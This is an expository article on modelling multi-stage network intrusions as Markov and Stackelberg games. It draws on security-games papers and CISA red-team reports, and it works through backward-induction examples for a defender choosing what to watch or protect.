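# Multi-stage attacks as Markov and Stackelberg games, and the cost of solving them by backward induction

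## What must a model of a multi-stage intrusion represent?

In a multi-stage intrusion, an attacker moves through a computer network in steps, for example from an employee's laptop to an administrator's account and then to the server with the valuable data. Game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results also depend on what others decide, treats the intruder and the defender as two players. In a Markov game, the situation changes with each move, partly by choice and partly by chance. In a Stackelberg game, one player commits to a policy first and the other studies it before acting. The textbook method for solving such games is backward induction, which starts with the last move and works towards the first. The number of situations it must consider grows exponentially with the size of the network, and it can give the wrong answer when the defender commits to a policy in advance.

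### A campaign and the layers it meets

A campaign is a whole intrusion, from first access to the attacker's goal. *A Dynamic Games Approach to Proactive Defense Strategies against Advanced Persistent Threats* (Huang and Zhu, 2019) divides it into reconnaissance (gathering information about the target), initial compromise (gaining the first foothold inside), privilege escalation (getting the rights of a more powerful account), lateral movement (spreading from machine to machine) and mission execution (such as stealing data or damaging physical equipment).

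In August 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published the results of two simulated campaigns. Its red team, staff who attack an organization to find its weak points, had run them at the same time with similar methods. *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs* (Paganini, 2026) describes the campaign against a government services organization. The team found a web application that still accepted its default login and used it to send phishing emails from a trusted internal address, which gave it a foothold on four workstations. A misconfigured certificate service then let an ordinary user request certificates in other people's names, including those of administrators. With administrator rights, the team reached every sensitive business system on its list, and from there the organization's cloud accounts, without anyone noticing.

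Defenses against such a campaign come in layers: an email filter, monitoring software on each workstation, limits on what each account may do, and barriers between parts of the network. At the other organization, a water utility, the monitoring worked. Three employees clicked on malicious links, and the software raised an alert each time. Staff cut the three machines off from the network after about ten, two and twenty minutes, according to eWeek's *CISA Red Team Tests Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps in Critical Infrastructure* (2026), and the red team lost its access. The test continued only because the utility's IT staff then ran the red team's code on an internal machine so that the team could test the remaining layers, which were weaker. A password in a plain-text file led to an over-privileged service account, and through it to control of the domain, the central system that manages logins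 and access permissions.

In a one-shot game, each player makes one choice and the payoffs follow. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) studies a well-known family of these games. The attacker picks a target from a list, the defender spreads a limited number of guards over the targets, and the payoffs depend on whether a guard covered the attacked target. This model fits an airport with more terminals than patrols reasonably well, but it fits both campaigns above poorly, because each move in them changed what both sides could do next. At the utility, isolating three workstations removed every move the red team had prepared. At the other organization, forging one certificate gave the red team moves it had not had a minute before. The defender's options change too, since resetting one user's password achieves little once the intruder can impersonate anybody.

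If a network has three layers and each stops half of all attempts, an intruder with only one attempt has a one in eight chance of getting through. But an intruder who gets past the outer layer usually keeps that foothold and can try the next layer again. If nobody evicts the intruder, each layer takes two attempts on average, the whole network takes six, and the intruder eventually succeeds. The outcome then depends on whether the defender notices and reacts between attempts, which a model with a single simultaneous choice cannot represent.

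The attacker's current access and credentials also matter more than how long the campaign has lasted. In an earlier test described by CISA (2024), the red team took over a server enclave through an unpatched web server, then got stuck because it had no credentials for the rest of the network. It later gained access to the whole domain through phishing and passwords it found along the way. A model therefore has to represent the current situation, let both players act on it, and allow for chance.

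Writers on this subject use "stage" for different things. Huang and Zhu map the phases of an attack onto the stages of their game, so a stage is something like privilege escalation. Neyman's *From Markov Chains to Stochastic Games* uses the word for a single time step. An attacker can spend forty time steps in one phase, so confusing the two meanings can lead to a serious misreading of the mathematics. Below, a phase is a part of a campaign, a layer is one of the defenses the attacker must pass, and a period is one time step of the game, in which each player acts once unless stated otherwise.

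### From a Markov chain to a game

A Markov chain is a system that moves between states at random, with probabilities that depend only on its present state. For example, a clean workstation might have a 2% chance of infection each day, and an infected one a 30% chance of a routine clean-up. How the infection happened, or how many earlier infections there were, does not change these probabilities.

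A Markov chain has no decision maker. If the defender can choose each day whether to wipe the workstation, which loses a morning's work, the chain becomes a Markov decision process, in which one decision maker's actions bring rewards or penalties and change the probabilities of the next state. If the intruder can also choose, between spreading to another machine and lying low, it becomes a stochastic game, often called a Markov game. Lloyd Shapley introduced this model in 1953, and Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, describe it as the first general dynamic model of a game.

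Farina (2024), in *Markov (aka stochastic) games*, defines a Markov game by a finite set of states, a set of actions for each player, a transition rule, a reward for each player, and a probability distribution over starting states. The transition rule $P(s' \mid s, a)$ gives the probability of moving to state $s'$ when the players choose the pair of actions $a$ in state $s$. The reward $r_i(s, a)$ is what player $i$ gets in that period. Specifying these components for a real network is a separate task.

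Neyman points out that a Markov decision process is a stochastic game with one player, and a Markov chain is a stochastic game in which every player has only one action in each state. He also notes that if the opponent follows a fixed rule that depends only on the current state, the remaining player faces an ordinary Markov decision process. An attacker who knows that the defender follows such a rule, and knows the rule, therefore has a single-player planning problem.

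A strategy is a complete rule for what to do in every situation. In general, it may depend on everything that has happened so far, as in "wipe the workstation at its third alert". A Markov strategy depends only on the current state and the period, as in "wipe it at any alert, except on the last day of the quarter". A stationary strategy depends only on the current state, as in "wipe it at any alert". A modeller can always make the third-alert rule Markov by including the number of past alerts in the state, though this adds states.

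A player using a mixed strategy chooses among actions at random with fixed probabilities. For example, a defender might inspect server A on a random 60% of nights and server B on the rest. This helps the defender because an attacker who knows the percentages still does not know which server the defender will inspect tonight.

A player's payoff is the sum of its rewards over the whole game. When the game has no fixed end, this sum usually carries a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less:

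$$u_i = \sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t \, r_i(s_t, a_t)$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a loss of 100 three periods from now counts as 72.9 today. One can also read $\gamma$ as the probability that the game continues for another period. The horizon is the number of periods. A thirty-day penetration test with one-day periods has a horizon of thirty, and it needs no discounting because a sum over finitely many periods stays finite. Farina notes that stationary strategies are usually not optimal with a finite horizon, because the best action depends on the time left. For example, an intruder has little reason to avoid detection on the last day of the test.

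In a zero-sum game one player's gain is the other's loss, as when a thief moves money from the victim's account to another. A general-sum game allows any payoffs. Ransomware is general-sum because a hospital that cannot work for a week loses far more than the attackers collect. According to Korzhyk and colleagues, the security games used in practice are not zero-sum. Citing earlier work, they explain that an attacker may care about the cost of mounting the attack, or its propaganda value, in ways that hardly affect the defender.

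A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by deviating alone. If a defender can inspect one of two equally valuable servers each night, and the intruder can attack one, then in equilibrium each chooses a server by a fair coin toss. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, the leader, here the defender, first commits to the strategy that is best for it, given that the follower sees that strategy and responds optimally. The follower may know that the defender inspects the first server with 60% probability, for example, but not which server the defender will inspect tonight.

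### What commitment is worth

*Computing Optimal Strategies to Commit to in Stochastic Games* (Letchford, MacDermed and colleagues, 2012) opens with a standard example that shows why going first can be an advantage. The leader picks a row and the follower a column. Each cell lists the leader's payoff first.

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **U** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **D** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

The game's payoffs fit a security example. The intruder either attacks (L) or stays away (R). The defender either runs expensive forensic logging (D), which does not stop an attack but gets the attacker caught afterwards, or saves the money (U). Logging lowers the defender's payoff by 1 whatever the intruder does, and an attack lowers it by 2. The intruder prefers to attack if the defender does not log, and to stay away if it does.

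If both choose at the same time, the defender does better with U in either column (1 against 0, 3 against 2), so it will not log. The intruder can work this out, so it attacks. The only Nash equilibrium is (U, L), where the defender gets 1.

If the defender visibly commits to D, the intruder's best reply is to stay away, and the defender gets 2. The defender can do better by mixing U and D. If it plays U with probability $p$, the intruder expects $p$ from attacking and $1 - p$ from staying away, so the intruder has no reason to attack as long as $p$ is at most one half. While the intruder stays away, the defender gets $3p + 2(1 - p) = 2 + p$. The defender's best choice is therefore $p = 1/2$, the largest value that still deters an attack, which gives it a payoff of 2.5.

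When the defender logs with probability exactly one half, the intruder is indifferent between attacking and staying away. If the intruder attacked, the defender would get only 0.5. Game theorists usually assume that the follower breaks ties in the leader's favor, so here the intruder stays away. They call the resulting solution a strong Stackelberg equilibrium. The defender can get almost as much without this assumption by logging with a probability slightly above one half. At 0.51, for example, the intruder strictly prefers to stay away and the defender gets 2.49. But without the assumption no best strategy would exist, because the defender could always gain a little more by moving closer to one half.

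Under this convention, commitment never hurts a leader who may mix, because the leader can always commit to its Nash strategy. In a zero-sum game, commitment doesn't help either. The Nash and Stackelberg values are equal because a Nash strategy already guards against the most damaging reply, so revealing it gives the opponent no advantage. The defender of the two servers, for example, loses nothing by announcing that it will choose by coin toss. Shapley's theorem, which Farina states, extends this to zero-sum stochastic games, where the value is the same whichever player has to fix its strategy first. Who commits first therefore matters only when the payoffs are general-sum, as they are in most accounts of real attacks.

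### Can a network defender really move first?

The defender's payoff of 2.5 depends on a commitment to logging that the defender has an incentive to break. Once the attacker has decided to stay away, logging wastes money, and the defender would get 3 by switching it off. The commitment works only if the attacker would find out that logging was off.

*Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (Conitzer, 2016) gives the usual argument that attackers learn the defender's strategy. The defender must choose a course of action every day, while the attacker can watch for as long as it likes before striking, so the defender builds a reputation for playing particular actions with particular frequencies. This reasoning lay behind the first systems in practical use, which scheduled checkpoints and dog patrols at Los Angeles airport and assigned air marshals to flights. The argument applies only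 partly to networks. Firewall rules and login requirements stay in place for months, and an intruder already inside can learn much more. At the government services organization, the red team read the security staff's email to check whether anyone had noticed the intrusion.

Korzhyk and colleagues note that in a Stackelberg equilibrium the defender must know the attacker's payoffs, but the attacker only has to know the defender's policy. In a Nash equilibrium the attacker cannot see that policy, so it must also know the defender's payoffs to predict it. They think this assumption is much harder to justify.

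The argument fails where the attacker cannot see the policy or will not make the effort to find out. Korzhyk and colleagues mention undercover officers as an example. In a network, the attacker may not know the threshold at which monitoring software raises an alert, or whether anybody reads the alerts. If the intruder in the logging example cannot tell whether logging is on, the defender will turn it off, the intruder will expect that, and the defender's payoff will return to 1.

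Most real defenses are partly visible. Conitzer models this by grouping the defender's actions so that the attacker can tell the groups apart but not the actions within a group. The defender can then earn a reputation for how often it uses each group, but the attacker knows that within a group the defender will always pick whichever action suits it best at the time. In his example, with four defender actions in two groups of two, the defender's payoff is 2 with no power to commit, 3.5 when only the groups are visible and 6.5 with full commitment. Visible groups therefore provide a third of the gain from full commitment in this game, though the proportion will differ in others.

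Commitment also assumes that the defender plays the strategy it has chosen, which an organization may fail to do. The government services organization's monitoring tools raised alerts on the intrusion, but its staff were dealing with thousands of false alarms and marked some of the real alerts as false too. An attacker who observes such an organization for long enough learns the policy it follows in practice, which may be much worse than the one it chose.

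In some games, the choice between Stackelberg and Nash equilibrium does not matter to the defender. Korzhyk and colleagues prove that if a guard who can cover a set of targets can also cover any subset of it, every Stackelberg strategy of the defender is also a Nash strategy. The defender can then play it without knowing whether the attacker is watching. The proof assumes that the attacker strikes a single target. When the attacker could strike several at once, the Stackelberg strategy was not part of any Nash equilibrium in a relatively large number of their test games. An intruder who compromises one machine after another on the way to a goal is closer to this second case, so a modeller of intrusions cannot count on the two equilibria giving the same defender strategy.

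## How is an intrusion campaign written as a stochastic game?

To write a campaign as a stochastic game, a modeller has to decide what counts as a state, what each player can do there, how likely each move is to work, what the results are worth and when play stops. With $d$ for the defender's action and $a$ for the attacker's, the game is

$$G = (S,\ A_D,\ A_A,\ P,\ r_D,\ r_A,\ \mu,\ \gamma,\ T)$$

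These are the parts of Farina's definition, with separate actions and rewards for the defender and the attacker. Here $\mu$ gives the probabilities of the starting states, and the discount factor $\gamma$ and horizon $T$ are additions. The action sets $A_D(s)$ and $A_A(s)$ vary with the state because, for example, an intruder with no foothold inside the company cannot search anyone's files. Two modellers can use this notation to model the same small company and end up with four states in one model and four billion in the other.

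### What a state records

In the smallest version of the game, the state is just the number of layers the intruder has passed. Three layers give four states, from 0 (outside) to 3 (at the goal). Rass and Zhu start from a similar picture, in which the attacker tries to get through a series of protective shells around a central target, and write it as a sequence of nested zero-sum games.

A state that records only the depth of the attack omits which machines the intruder holds, with what rights, and which defenses are still running. Lye and Wing (2002), in *Game Strategies in Network Security*, include much of this in the state. Their network has a public web server, a private file server and a private workstation, and they treat the outside world as a fourth computer. For each of the three machines, the state lists the software running on it, including anything the attacker has planted, and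 records whether the attacker has taken over a user account and whether data on the machine has been stolen or corrupted. It also records the traffic on four network links, each at one of four levels, since a jump in traffic may be the administrator's first sign of trouble. There are 63 possible software lists, so each machine has 63 × 2 × 2 = 252 conditions, and the whole network has 252³ × 4⁴ states, or about four billion. Lye and Wing chose by hand the 18 states relevant to the attacks they considered.

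An attack graph lies between these extremes. *Towards High-Resolution Multi-Stage Security Games* (Laszka, Koutsoukos and Vorobeychik, 2019) represents a system as linked components, each of which may be a subnetwork, a computer or a single program. The state contains the set of components the attacker controls and the set it has knocked out or slowed down. With twenty components, the attacker could control any of about a million different sets. Tracking sets matters because components depend on each other. In *Stochastic Games for Security in Networks with Interdependent Nodes* (2010), edge weights represent how strongly one node influences another, and losing one node changes the vulnerability and value of the rest. Scoring each machine separately and adding up the scores would miss this effect.

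A chain of layers models the intruder's persistence but not detours. In a chain, every intruder must pass every layer, so strengthening any layer slows every attack. In a graph, the intruder may go around the strengthened layer, as the red team that CISA described in 2024 did when it got stuck in a server enclave and came back by phishing. A chain will therefore tend to overstate the value of a defense that blocks only one route. A graph can include other routes, but it needs many more states and contains only the routes that somebody thought of or scanned for.

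### What each side can do

Lye and Wing's attacker can attack a service on the web server, deface the website, install a sniffer (a program that captures passwords from network traffic), release a virus that floods the network, crack an administrator's password, copy data, shut the network down, or do nothing. The administrator mostly repairs damage by removing compromised accounts and viruses, restarting services and restoring the website, but can also install a program that detects sniffers. Lye and Wing give the administrator no actions in states where it cannot notice a compromised account. This is a crude way to represent ignorance, because the administrator's strategy still depends on the true state. A proper treatment needs hidden states.

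Laszka and colleagues separate prevention from response. At time 0, before the attacker can move, the defender may add spare components, vary the software across machines, remove links, harden components and place intrusion detectors. After that, it may only respond, by cutting links to suspect components, resetting them to a known clean condition or reconfiguring the components it still controls. They argue that the usual two-step security games cover only prevention.

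The split makes it possible to compare removing a link in advance with cutting it after an alarm. Removing it in advance inconveniences users every day, whether or not there is an attack. Cutting it after an alarm disrupts nothing until then, but the alarm may come late or be false. Taken literally, the split also prevents the defender from hardening a server halfway through a campaign, which real defenders do.

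A model that treats each measure separately also shows that some of them can backfire, which a model with a single number for "security investment" cannot show. Spare copies of a database help against an attacker who wants to take the service down, but they hurt if the attacker wants to read the data, because access to any one copy is enough. Varied software hinders an attacker who needs several machines, since each needs its own exploit. But if one machine out of many is enough, more kinds of software make it more likely that at least one has a vulnerability.

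Modeling actions in more detail requires more detailed states. When the defender resets a machine in the model of Laszka and colleagues, the attacker loses control of it, but it stays unavailable for several periods, so the state must include the number of periods remaining. The number of actions also grows. A defender who may cut any combination of twenty links has over a million choices in every period.

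### Chances and payoffs

The transition probabilities determine how often a move works. In Lye and Wing's model, an attacker who keeps up an attack on the web server gains access with probability 0.5 in each period, and cracking an administrator's password works with probability 0.9. They chose such figures by intuition and suggested case studies, statistics and simulation as better sources. Laszka and colleagues add that an attack usually becomes more likely to succeed as the attacker controls more of the system, because neighboring components trust each other.

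For the payoffs, one can write

$$r_D = -\ell(s) - c(d) - q(s,d), \qquad r_A = g(s) - k(a)$$

where $\ell$ is the damage done in the state, $c$ the direct cost of the defender's action, $q$ the service lost because of it, $g$ the attacker's gain and $k$ the cost of its attack. Taking a payroll server offline for a day may cost little in staff time and a great deal in $q$. Even if the attacker gains exactly what the defender loses, so that $g = \ell$, the game is in general not zero-sum, because each side also pays for its own actions.

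The shape of $\ell$ depends on the attacker's goal. For stolen information, Laszka and colleagues recommend a function with diminishing returns, because the tenth mailbox mostly repeats what the first nine contained. For tampering, they recommend increasing returns. If three machines store the same record and check each other, altering one or two achieves little unless the attacker also alters the third.

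Lye and Wing measure payoffs in minutes of the administrator's recovery work, with some figures from their department's network manager. Removing a compromised account and restarting the web service takes 10 minutes, and restoring a defaced website takes 99. Data theft cannot be repaired, so they gave it a very high number, 999. That number is a judgement of how bad a theft is rather than a recovery time, and it determines much of the solution.

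### One small network, solved

Lye and Wing worked out three attack scenarios. In the first, the attacker breaks into the web server, defaces the website and leaves. In the second, the attacker uses the web server to release a virus that floods the internal links until the network stops working. At one point the flood gets worse with probability 0.8 even if the attacker does nothing more, and with probability 0.2 the administrator notices and recovers the system. In the third, the attacker plants a sniffer on the web server, collects passwords, cracks the administrator's password on the file server or the workstation, and copies the data. The attack that begins this scenario raises traffic on two links, so the administrator may become suspicious and install a sniffer detector in time.

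They then computed a Nash equilibrium in stationary strategies with a nonlinear program, which took about 45 minutes on a 600 MHz Pentium III for 18 states and three actions per player. These are some of the resulting state values, in minutes of recovery work:

| State | Attacker | Administrator |
|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | 210.2 | −206.8 |
| Website defaced | 80.4 | −80.0 |
| Sniffer on the web server | 716.3 | −715.1 |
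| Workstation or file server taken over | 1,065.5 | −1,049.2 |

A sniffer that has not yet captured anything is worth more than three times as much to the attacker as the normal state, because of the states it can lead to. An administrator could use these values to decide which alarms to answer first.

At equilibrium, an attacker who has just broken into the web server defaces the site with probability 0.33, installs a sniffer with probability 0.10 and otherwise does nothing. The administrator removes the account and restarts the service with probability 0.67, installs the detector with probability 0.19 and otherwise does nothing. Lye and Wing say the attacker prefers defacing because it does more damage on balance, since a sniffer might get the attacker caught. But if one action had a higher expected payoff, the attacker would always choose it. Shamma (2010), in *Science of Security and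 Game Theory*, uses a simpler monitoring game to show that at a mixed equilibrium both players are indifferent between their actions, and each player's probabilities depend on the opponent's payoffs. The ratio of 0.33 to 0.10 therefore keeps the administrator from gaining by changing strategy, and it is a poor guide to what a real intruder would prefer.

The program found one equilibrium, and there may be others. Lye and Wing count multiple equilibria as an advantage of general-sum games, because the administrator would learn more about possible attacks from each additional one. But an administrator who knows two equilibria still has to guess which one the attacker is playing.

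### Whose turn it is, and when play stops

In Lye and Wing's model the players act simultaneously, while in Laszka and colleagues' model they alternate, with the defender moving first. To fit alternating moves into the standard definition of a stochastic game, Laszka and colleagues add a state variable that records whose turn it is and flips after every move. Only that player has actions available, so each period is a single move by one player. If the game stops after two periods, it is an ordinary one-shot Stackelberg game.

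Alternating moves describe alarm and response well, and only one player has to choose in each state, but they remove surprise. In the earlier example of two equally valuable servers, if both players choose at once, a defender who tosses a coin to decide which server to inspect is protected half the time. If the defender moves first and the intruder can see the inspection, the intruder always attacks the other server. The modeller can keep some surprise by hiding the defender's move, but then the state is no longer fully visible to both players.

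The ending can matter just as much, as in this example of a three-layer chain with invented numbers. In each period, the intruder either tries the next layer or lies low, and the defender either hunts for intruders or does not. If a hunt finds the intruder, the intruder goes back to depth 0.

| | Intruder tries the next layer | Intruder lies low |
|---|---|---|
| **Defender hunts** | found 60%, gets through 20%, stays 20% | found 20%, stays 80% |
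| **Defender does not hunt** | gets through 50%, stays 50% | stays 100% |

The defender loses 2 for each hunt, in staff time and interrupted work, and 100 if the intruder reaches the goal, which ends the game. An intruder who keeps trying needs six periods on average to reach the goal if the defender never hunts, and 105 if it hunts in every period.

If the game has no deadline and no discounting, the intruder eventually succeeds. A defender who always hunts pays an average of 210 for the hunts and still loses the 100, so it would do better not to hunt. If the campaign instead ends after thirty periods, perhaps because the stolen plans will be out of date by then, hunting throughout cuts the intruder's chance of success from near certainty to about 24%, and the defender's expected cost from 100 to about 77. Discounting also makes delaying the intruder valuable to the defender. In this example,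 whether hunting is worthwhile depends on how the game ends, so a modeller who chooses the ending for mathematical convenience also decides that question.

A campaign can also be written as a series of linked games. *On Multi-Phase and Multi-Stage Game-Theoretic Modeling of Advanced Persistent Threats*, by Zhu and Rass, divides a campaign by patient, skilled intruders into three major phases, models each phase as its own game, and connects the games at transition points that resemble milestones in the attacker's progress. An attacker who wins one game goes on to play the next. The modeller can therefore use different kinds of game for phishing, which might be a single guess about which employees to target, and for weeks of movement between servers. However, a sequence that only runs forward does not describe the red team that went back to phishing after weeks inside a server enclave, because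 that team would have to return to an earlier game.

### An inspector who comes at random times

In all these models the two players move at the same rate, but a real intruder may take ten steps in a night when nobody is watching. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers* (Kouam and Rass, 2026) addresses this imbalance. The intruder is already somewhere on an attack graph without loops. The defender protects a fixed number of nodes, leaves, and returns after a random time. Meanwhile the intruder moves towards a target and is always caught if it enters a protected node. The game is zero-sum, and the payoff is the probability that the intruder reaches a target before the defender returns.

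Let the intruder take $\lambda$ steps per unit of time on average and the defender return $\lambda_D$ times, both at random moments. Whatever has happened so far, the next event is a step by the intruder with probability $\lambda/(\lambda+\lambda_D)$ and the defender's return otherwise. The number of steps $N$ that the intruder manages in one absence therefore satisfies

$$\Pr(N \ge n) = \left(\frac{\lambda}{\lambda + \lambda_D}\right)^n$$

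Kouam and Rass set $\lambda = 2$ and $\lambda_D = 1$ in all their experiments, so the intruder takes each further step with probability 2/3. It reaches a target two steps away with probability 44%, and one five steps away with probability 13%. Once the defender has placed its protection, the intruder faces a Markov decision process whose state is its position and the number of steps it has taken. Kouam and Rass prove that an unguarded route of length $n$ has value $\Pr(N \ge n)$, so an intruder who knows where the protection is takes the shortest route that avoids it. The defender does not know where the intruder is, and acts as if a copy of the intruder might be at every node other than the targets.

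They solve this game under three assumptions about what the intruder knows. In the Stackelberg case, the intruder has seen the placement and responds optimally to it, and the defender looks for the placement that does best against this response. They compute it with a mixed-integer linear program, an optimization in which some variables can only be 0 or 1. An intruder who knows nothing treats all placements as equally likely and plans its route accordingly. The defender can work out that route in advance, so it searches the possible placements for the one that blocks the intruder best.

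Under the remaining assumption, the intruder has beliefs about how likely each node is to be protected. The model allows these beliefs to be badly wrong, both about which nodes are protected and about how many, although the abstract describes them as accurate. The defender shapes them by leaking misleading traces for the intruder's reconnaissance to find. The defender knows the probability distribution the beliefs come from, but not the beliefs themselves. So it draws many possible beliefs from this distribution, computes the intruder's best route for each, and chooses the placement that gives the intruder the lowest average success rate. By the paper's bound, 738 draws are enough to estimate the success rate against a given placement to within 0.05 with 95% confidence.

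Against any given placement of defences, an intruder who guesses where they are does at most as well as one who knows, so the defender's result is at least as good as in the Stackelberg case. Kouam and Rass show with a six-node example that it can be strictly better. Two short routes, through node B or node C, succeed with probability 0.80 if unguarded, and a long one through D and E succeeds with probability 0.35. The defender can protect one node. If the intruder sees which, it takes an open short route and succeeds with probability 0.80. If it only suspects that B is slightly less likely to be guarded than C, it goes through B, and a defender who knows of this suspicion protects B and stops it. (The printed example has the inequality reversed, so the intruder prefers the route it thinks is better guarded. The argument holds once the two beliefs are swapped.) The gain disappears if the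 defender misjudges which node the intruder thinks is less likely to be guarded.

Kouam and Rass let the defender use only fixed placements, because organizations find random ones hard to carry out. In this example, that restriction helps the intruder. If the defender instead protects B or C by a coin toss, and the intruder knows about the toss but not its result, each short route succeeds with probability 0.40 and the long one still with 0.35. The intruder's best chance then falls from 0.80 to 0.40 without any deception, so much of the damage a well-informed intruder does in this model comes from the defender's predictability. If reconnaissance reveals the actual placement, the coin toss doesn't help.

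They tested the three versions on attack graphs of two robots and of Unguard, a deliberately vulnerable web application. They compared the optimal placements with two simple rules, protecting the shortest route to the target and protecting nodes at random. On the smallest graph, which has 9 nodes and models a robot arm, the optimal placements beat both rules and concentrated on the nodes nearest the targets.

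The graph of the mobile robot MiR100 has 16 nodes, 24 edges and few alternative routes. One node lies on every path from one of the four entry points to three of the four targets. The placements and success rates were the same under all three assumptions about the intruder's knowledge. With five protected nodes, the intruder succeeded with probability 0.025 under the optimized placement and 0.167 under the shortest-route rule. When the defender could protect only one node, both methods gave the same node.

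Unguard's graph has 33 nodes, 57 edges and four largely independent lines of attack, and no single node blocks them all. Here the three assumptions led to different placements. The intruder's success rate fell from about 0.375 with one protected node to 0.09 with five, while the shortest-route rule with five nodes left it at 0.275 because the intruder switched to a parallel route. The most useful nodes were shared ones, such as a database that lies on two of the four lines of attack. This suggests that finding out what an intruder knows is worth the effort mainly in networks with many routes. In a network that is close to a chain, the bottlenecks determine which nodes to protect.

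The comparison somewhat overstates the optimization's advantage because both rules are weak baselines. For the MiR100, Kouam and Rass also report a standard measure of how many shortest paths run through each node, and its two highest-ranking nodes are the first two that the optimization protects. They do not test a rule based on that measure. They acknowledge that the model is limited because its sensors never miss and its defender learns nothing from one inspection that it could use at the next.

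The payoff covers only one absence of the defender, but a campaign may last through many. If every absence gave the intruder an independent 0.09 chance of success, it would succeed at least once in ten absences with probability 0.61. An intruder that keeps its footholds between inspections would probably do better. The defender therefore has to choose its placement after each inspection based on what has happened before and on the inspections still to come.

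## How does backward induction solve such a game?

The best action in one period depends on the values of the states that could come next, and those values depend on later periods. Backward induction therefore starts with the last period. Nothing follows it, so each state there is a one-shot game, and solving that game gives the state's value. In the period before, the players add these values to their immediate payoffs, which makes each state a one-shot game again. Repeating this step back to the first period solves the whole game.

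### Shapley's recursion

Shapley's *Stochastic Games* (1953) introduced this recursion for zero-sum games. Let $V_n(s)$ be what state $s$ is worth to the attacker with $n$ periods left, and let $V_0(s) = 0$. The stage game in state $s$ is a table with a row for each attacker action $a$ and a column for each defender action $d$. Each entry is the immediate payoff plus the expected value of the next state:

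$$Q_n(s,a,d) = r(s,a,d) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a,d)\, V_{n-1}(s')$$

$$V_n(s) = \operatorname{val}\, Q_n(s,\cdot,\cdot)$$

Here $r$ is the attacker's payoff, which the defender loses, and $\gamma$ can be 1 if the game has a fixed end. val is the value of the table as a zero-sum game, meaning the highest average payoff the attacker can guarantee by mixing rows, which is also the lowest the defender can hold the attacker to by mixing columns.

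*A tutorial on Zero-sum Stochastic Games* (Renault, 2019) gives a short proof that the recursion is correct. The attacker can guarantee itself at least $V_n(s)$ by playing an optimal mix in the current stage game and then an optimal strategy in the rest of the game. The defender can hold the attacker to at most $V_n(s)$ in the same way, so neither can do better. These strategies are Markov, so neither player would gain by remembering earlier moves.

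The strategies found by backward induction are also optimal from every state, including states the players never expect to reach, so they form a Markov perfect equilibrium. The game can also be solved as a single huge table that lists every complete strategy of each player. *Minimally Modifying a Markov Game to Achieve Any Nash Equilibrium and Value* (2023) points out that an equilibrium found that way is in general not Markov perfect, because it can depend on commitments about stage games that nobody visits. Such an equilibrium may leave the defender with a bad plan if an intruder unexpectedly reaches one of those stage games.

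### One stage game as a linear program

Suppose a network has three layers, and the state is the number of layers the attacker has passed. In each period, the attacker tries route 1 or route 2 through the next layer, and the defender simultaneously chooses one of the two to watch. In this invented example, route 1 succeeds with probability 0.8 if unwatched and 0.2 if watched, and route 2 with probability 0.5 if unwatched and 0.1 if watched. If an attempt fails on an unwatched route, the attacker stays put and can try again. If it fails on a watched route, the defender evicts the attacker, who goes back to the start. The attacker gets 1 for passing all three layers in time and 0 otherwise, so the value of a state is the attacker's chance of success from that state.

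With one period left and two layers passed, only the success probabilities matter:

| | Defender watches route 1 | Defender watches route 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Attacker takes route 1** | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| **Attacker takes route 2** | 0.5 | 0.1 |

No pair of fixed actions is stable here, because the attacker wants the route that the defender is not watching and the defender wants to watch the route the attacker takes. The defender can find its best mix with a linear program, an optimization in which the objective and all the constraints are linear. It chooses probabilities $y(d)$ and a number $z$ to

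$$\text{minimize } z \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_d y(d)\, Q(a,d) \le z \ \text{ for every } a, \qquad \sum_d y(d) = 1, \qquad y(d) \ge 0.$$

Each constraint keeps one attacker action from earning more than $z$, so the smallest possible $z$ is the value of the stage game. If the defender watches route 1 with probability $y$, the two constraints are

$$0.2y + 0.8(1-y) \le z, \qquad 0.5y + 0.1(1-y) \le z.$$

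Both left-hand sides equal 0.38 at $y = 0.7$. The attacker would get more than 0.38 from route 1 if the defender watched that route less often, and from route 2 if the defender watched route 1 more often.

The same program also gives the attacker's mix. *Dynamic Operational Planning in Warfare* (McCarthy, Dahan and White, 2024) notes that one player's mix comes from the program's ordinary solution and the other's from its dual solution. A solver reports the dual solution as one value per constraint, the rate at which the optimum changes when that constraint changes slightly. Here the values are 0.4 for route 1 and 0.6 for route 2, so the attacker takes route 1 with probability 0.4. If route 1's chance of success rose by 0.01 in both columns, the attacker's overall chance would rise by 0.004. The attacker uses the easier route less than half the time because the defender watches it 70% of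 the time.

Some stage games don't need a linear program. McCarthy and colleagues model a military campaign in which two sides fight over objectives along supply lines, and prove that many of their stage games have an equilibrium in fixed actions or contain actions that a player can ignore. Their solver checks for these cases first, which cut its running time by 72%. These checks don't help with the layered network, because the attacker can guarantee only 0.2 with a fixed route, while the defender can hold the attacker only to 0.5 with a fixed watch.

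### Working back to the start

With two periods left and two layers passed, a failed attempt need not be the end. An attacker who fails on the unwatched route has one more try, worth 0.38. An evicted attacker would have to pass three layers in one period, so eviction is worth 0. The stage game is now:

| | Defender watches route 1 | Defender watches route 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Attacker takes route 1** | 0.2 | 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.38 = 0.876 |
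| **Attacker takes route 2** | 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.38 = 0.69 | 0.1 |

The game's value is 0.462. With the second chance, the defender watches route 1 with probability 0.61 instead of 0.70, and the attacker takes it with probability 0.47 instead of 0.40. Because route 2 fails more often, the second chance raises the attacker's value for an unwatched route 2 by 0.19 and for an unwatched route 1 by only 0.076, so the defender has to watch route 2 more.

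If the defender ignored the future and still watched route 1 with probability 0.7, the attacker could take route 2 and succeed with probability 0.7 × 0.69 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.513. By planning one period ahead, the defender limits the attacker's probability of success to 0.462.

Repeating the calculation for every state gives the attacker's chance of success:

| Periods left | No layer passed | One layer passed | Two layers passed |
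|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.380 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.144 | 0.462 |
| 3 | 0.055 | 0.207 | 0.478 |
| 4 | 0.113 | 0.248 | 0.504 |

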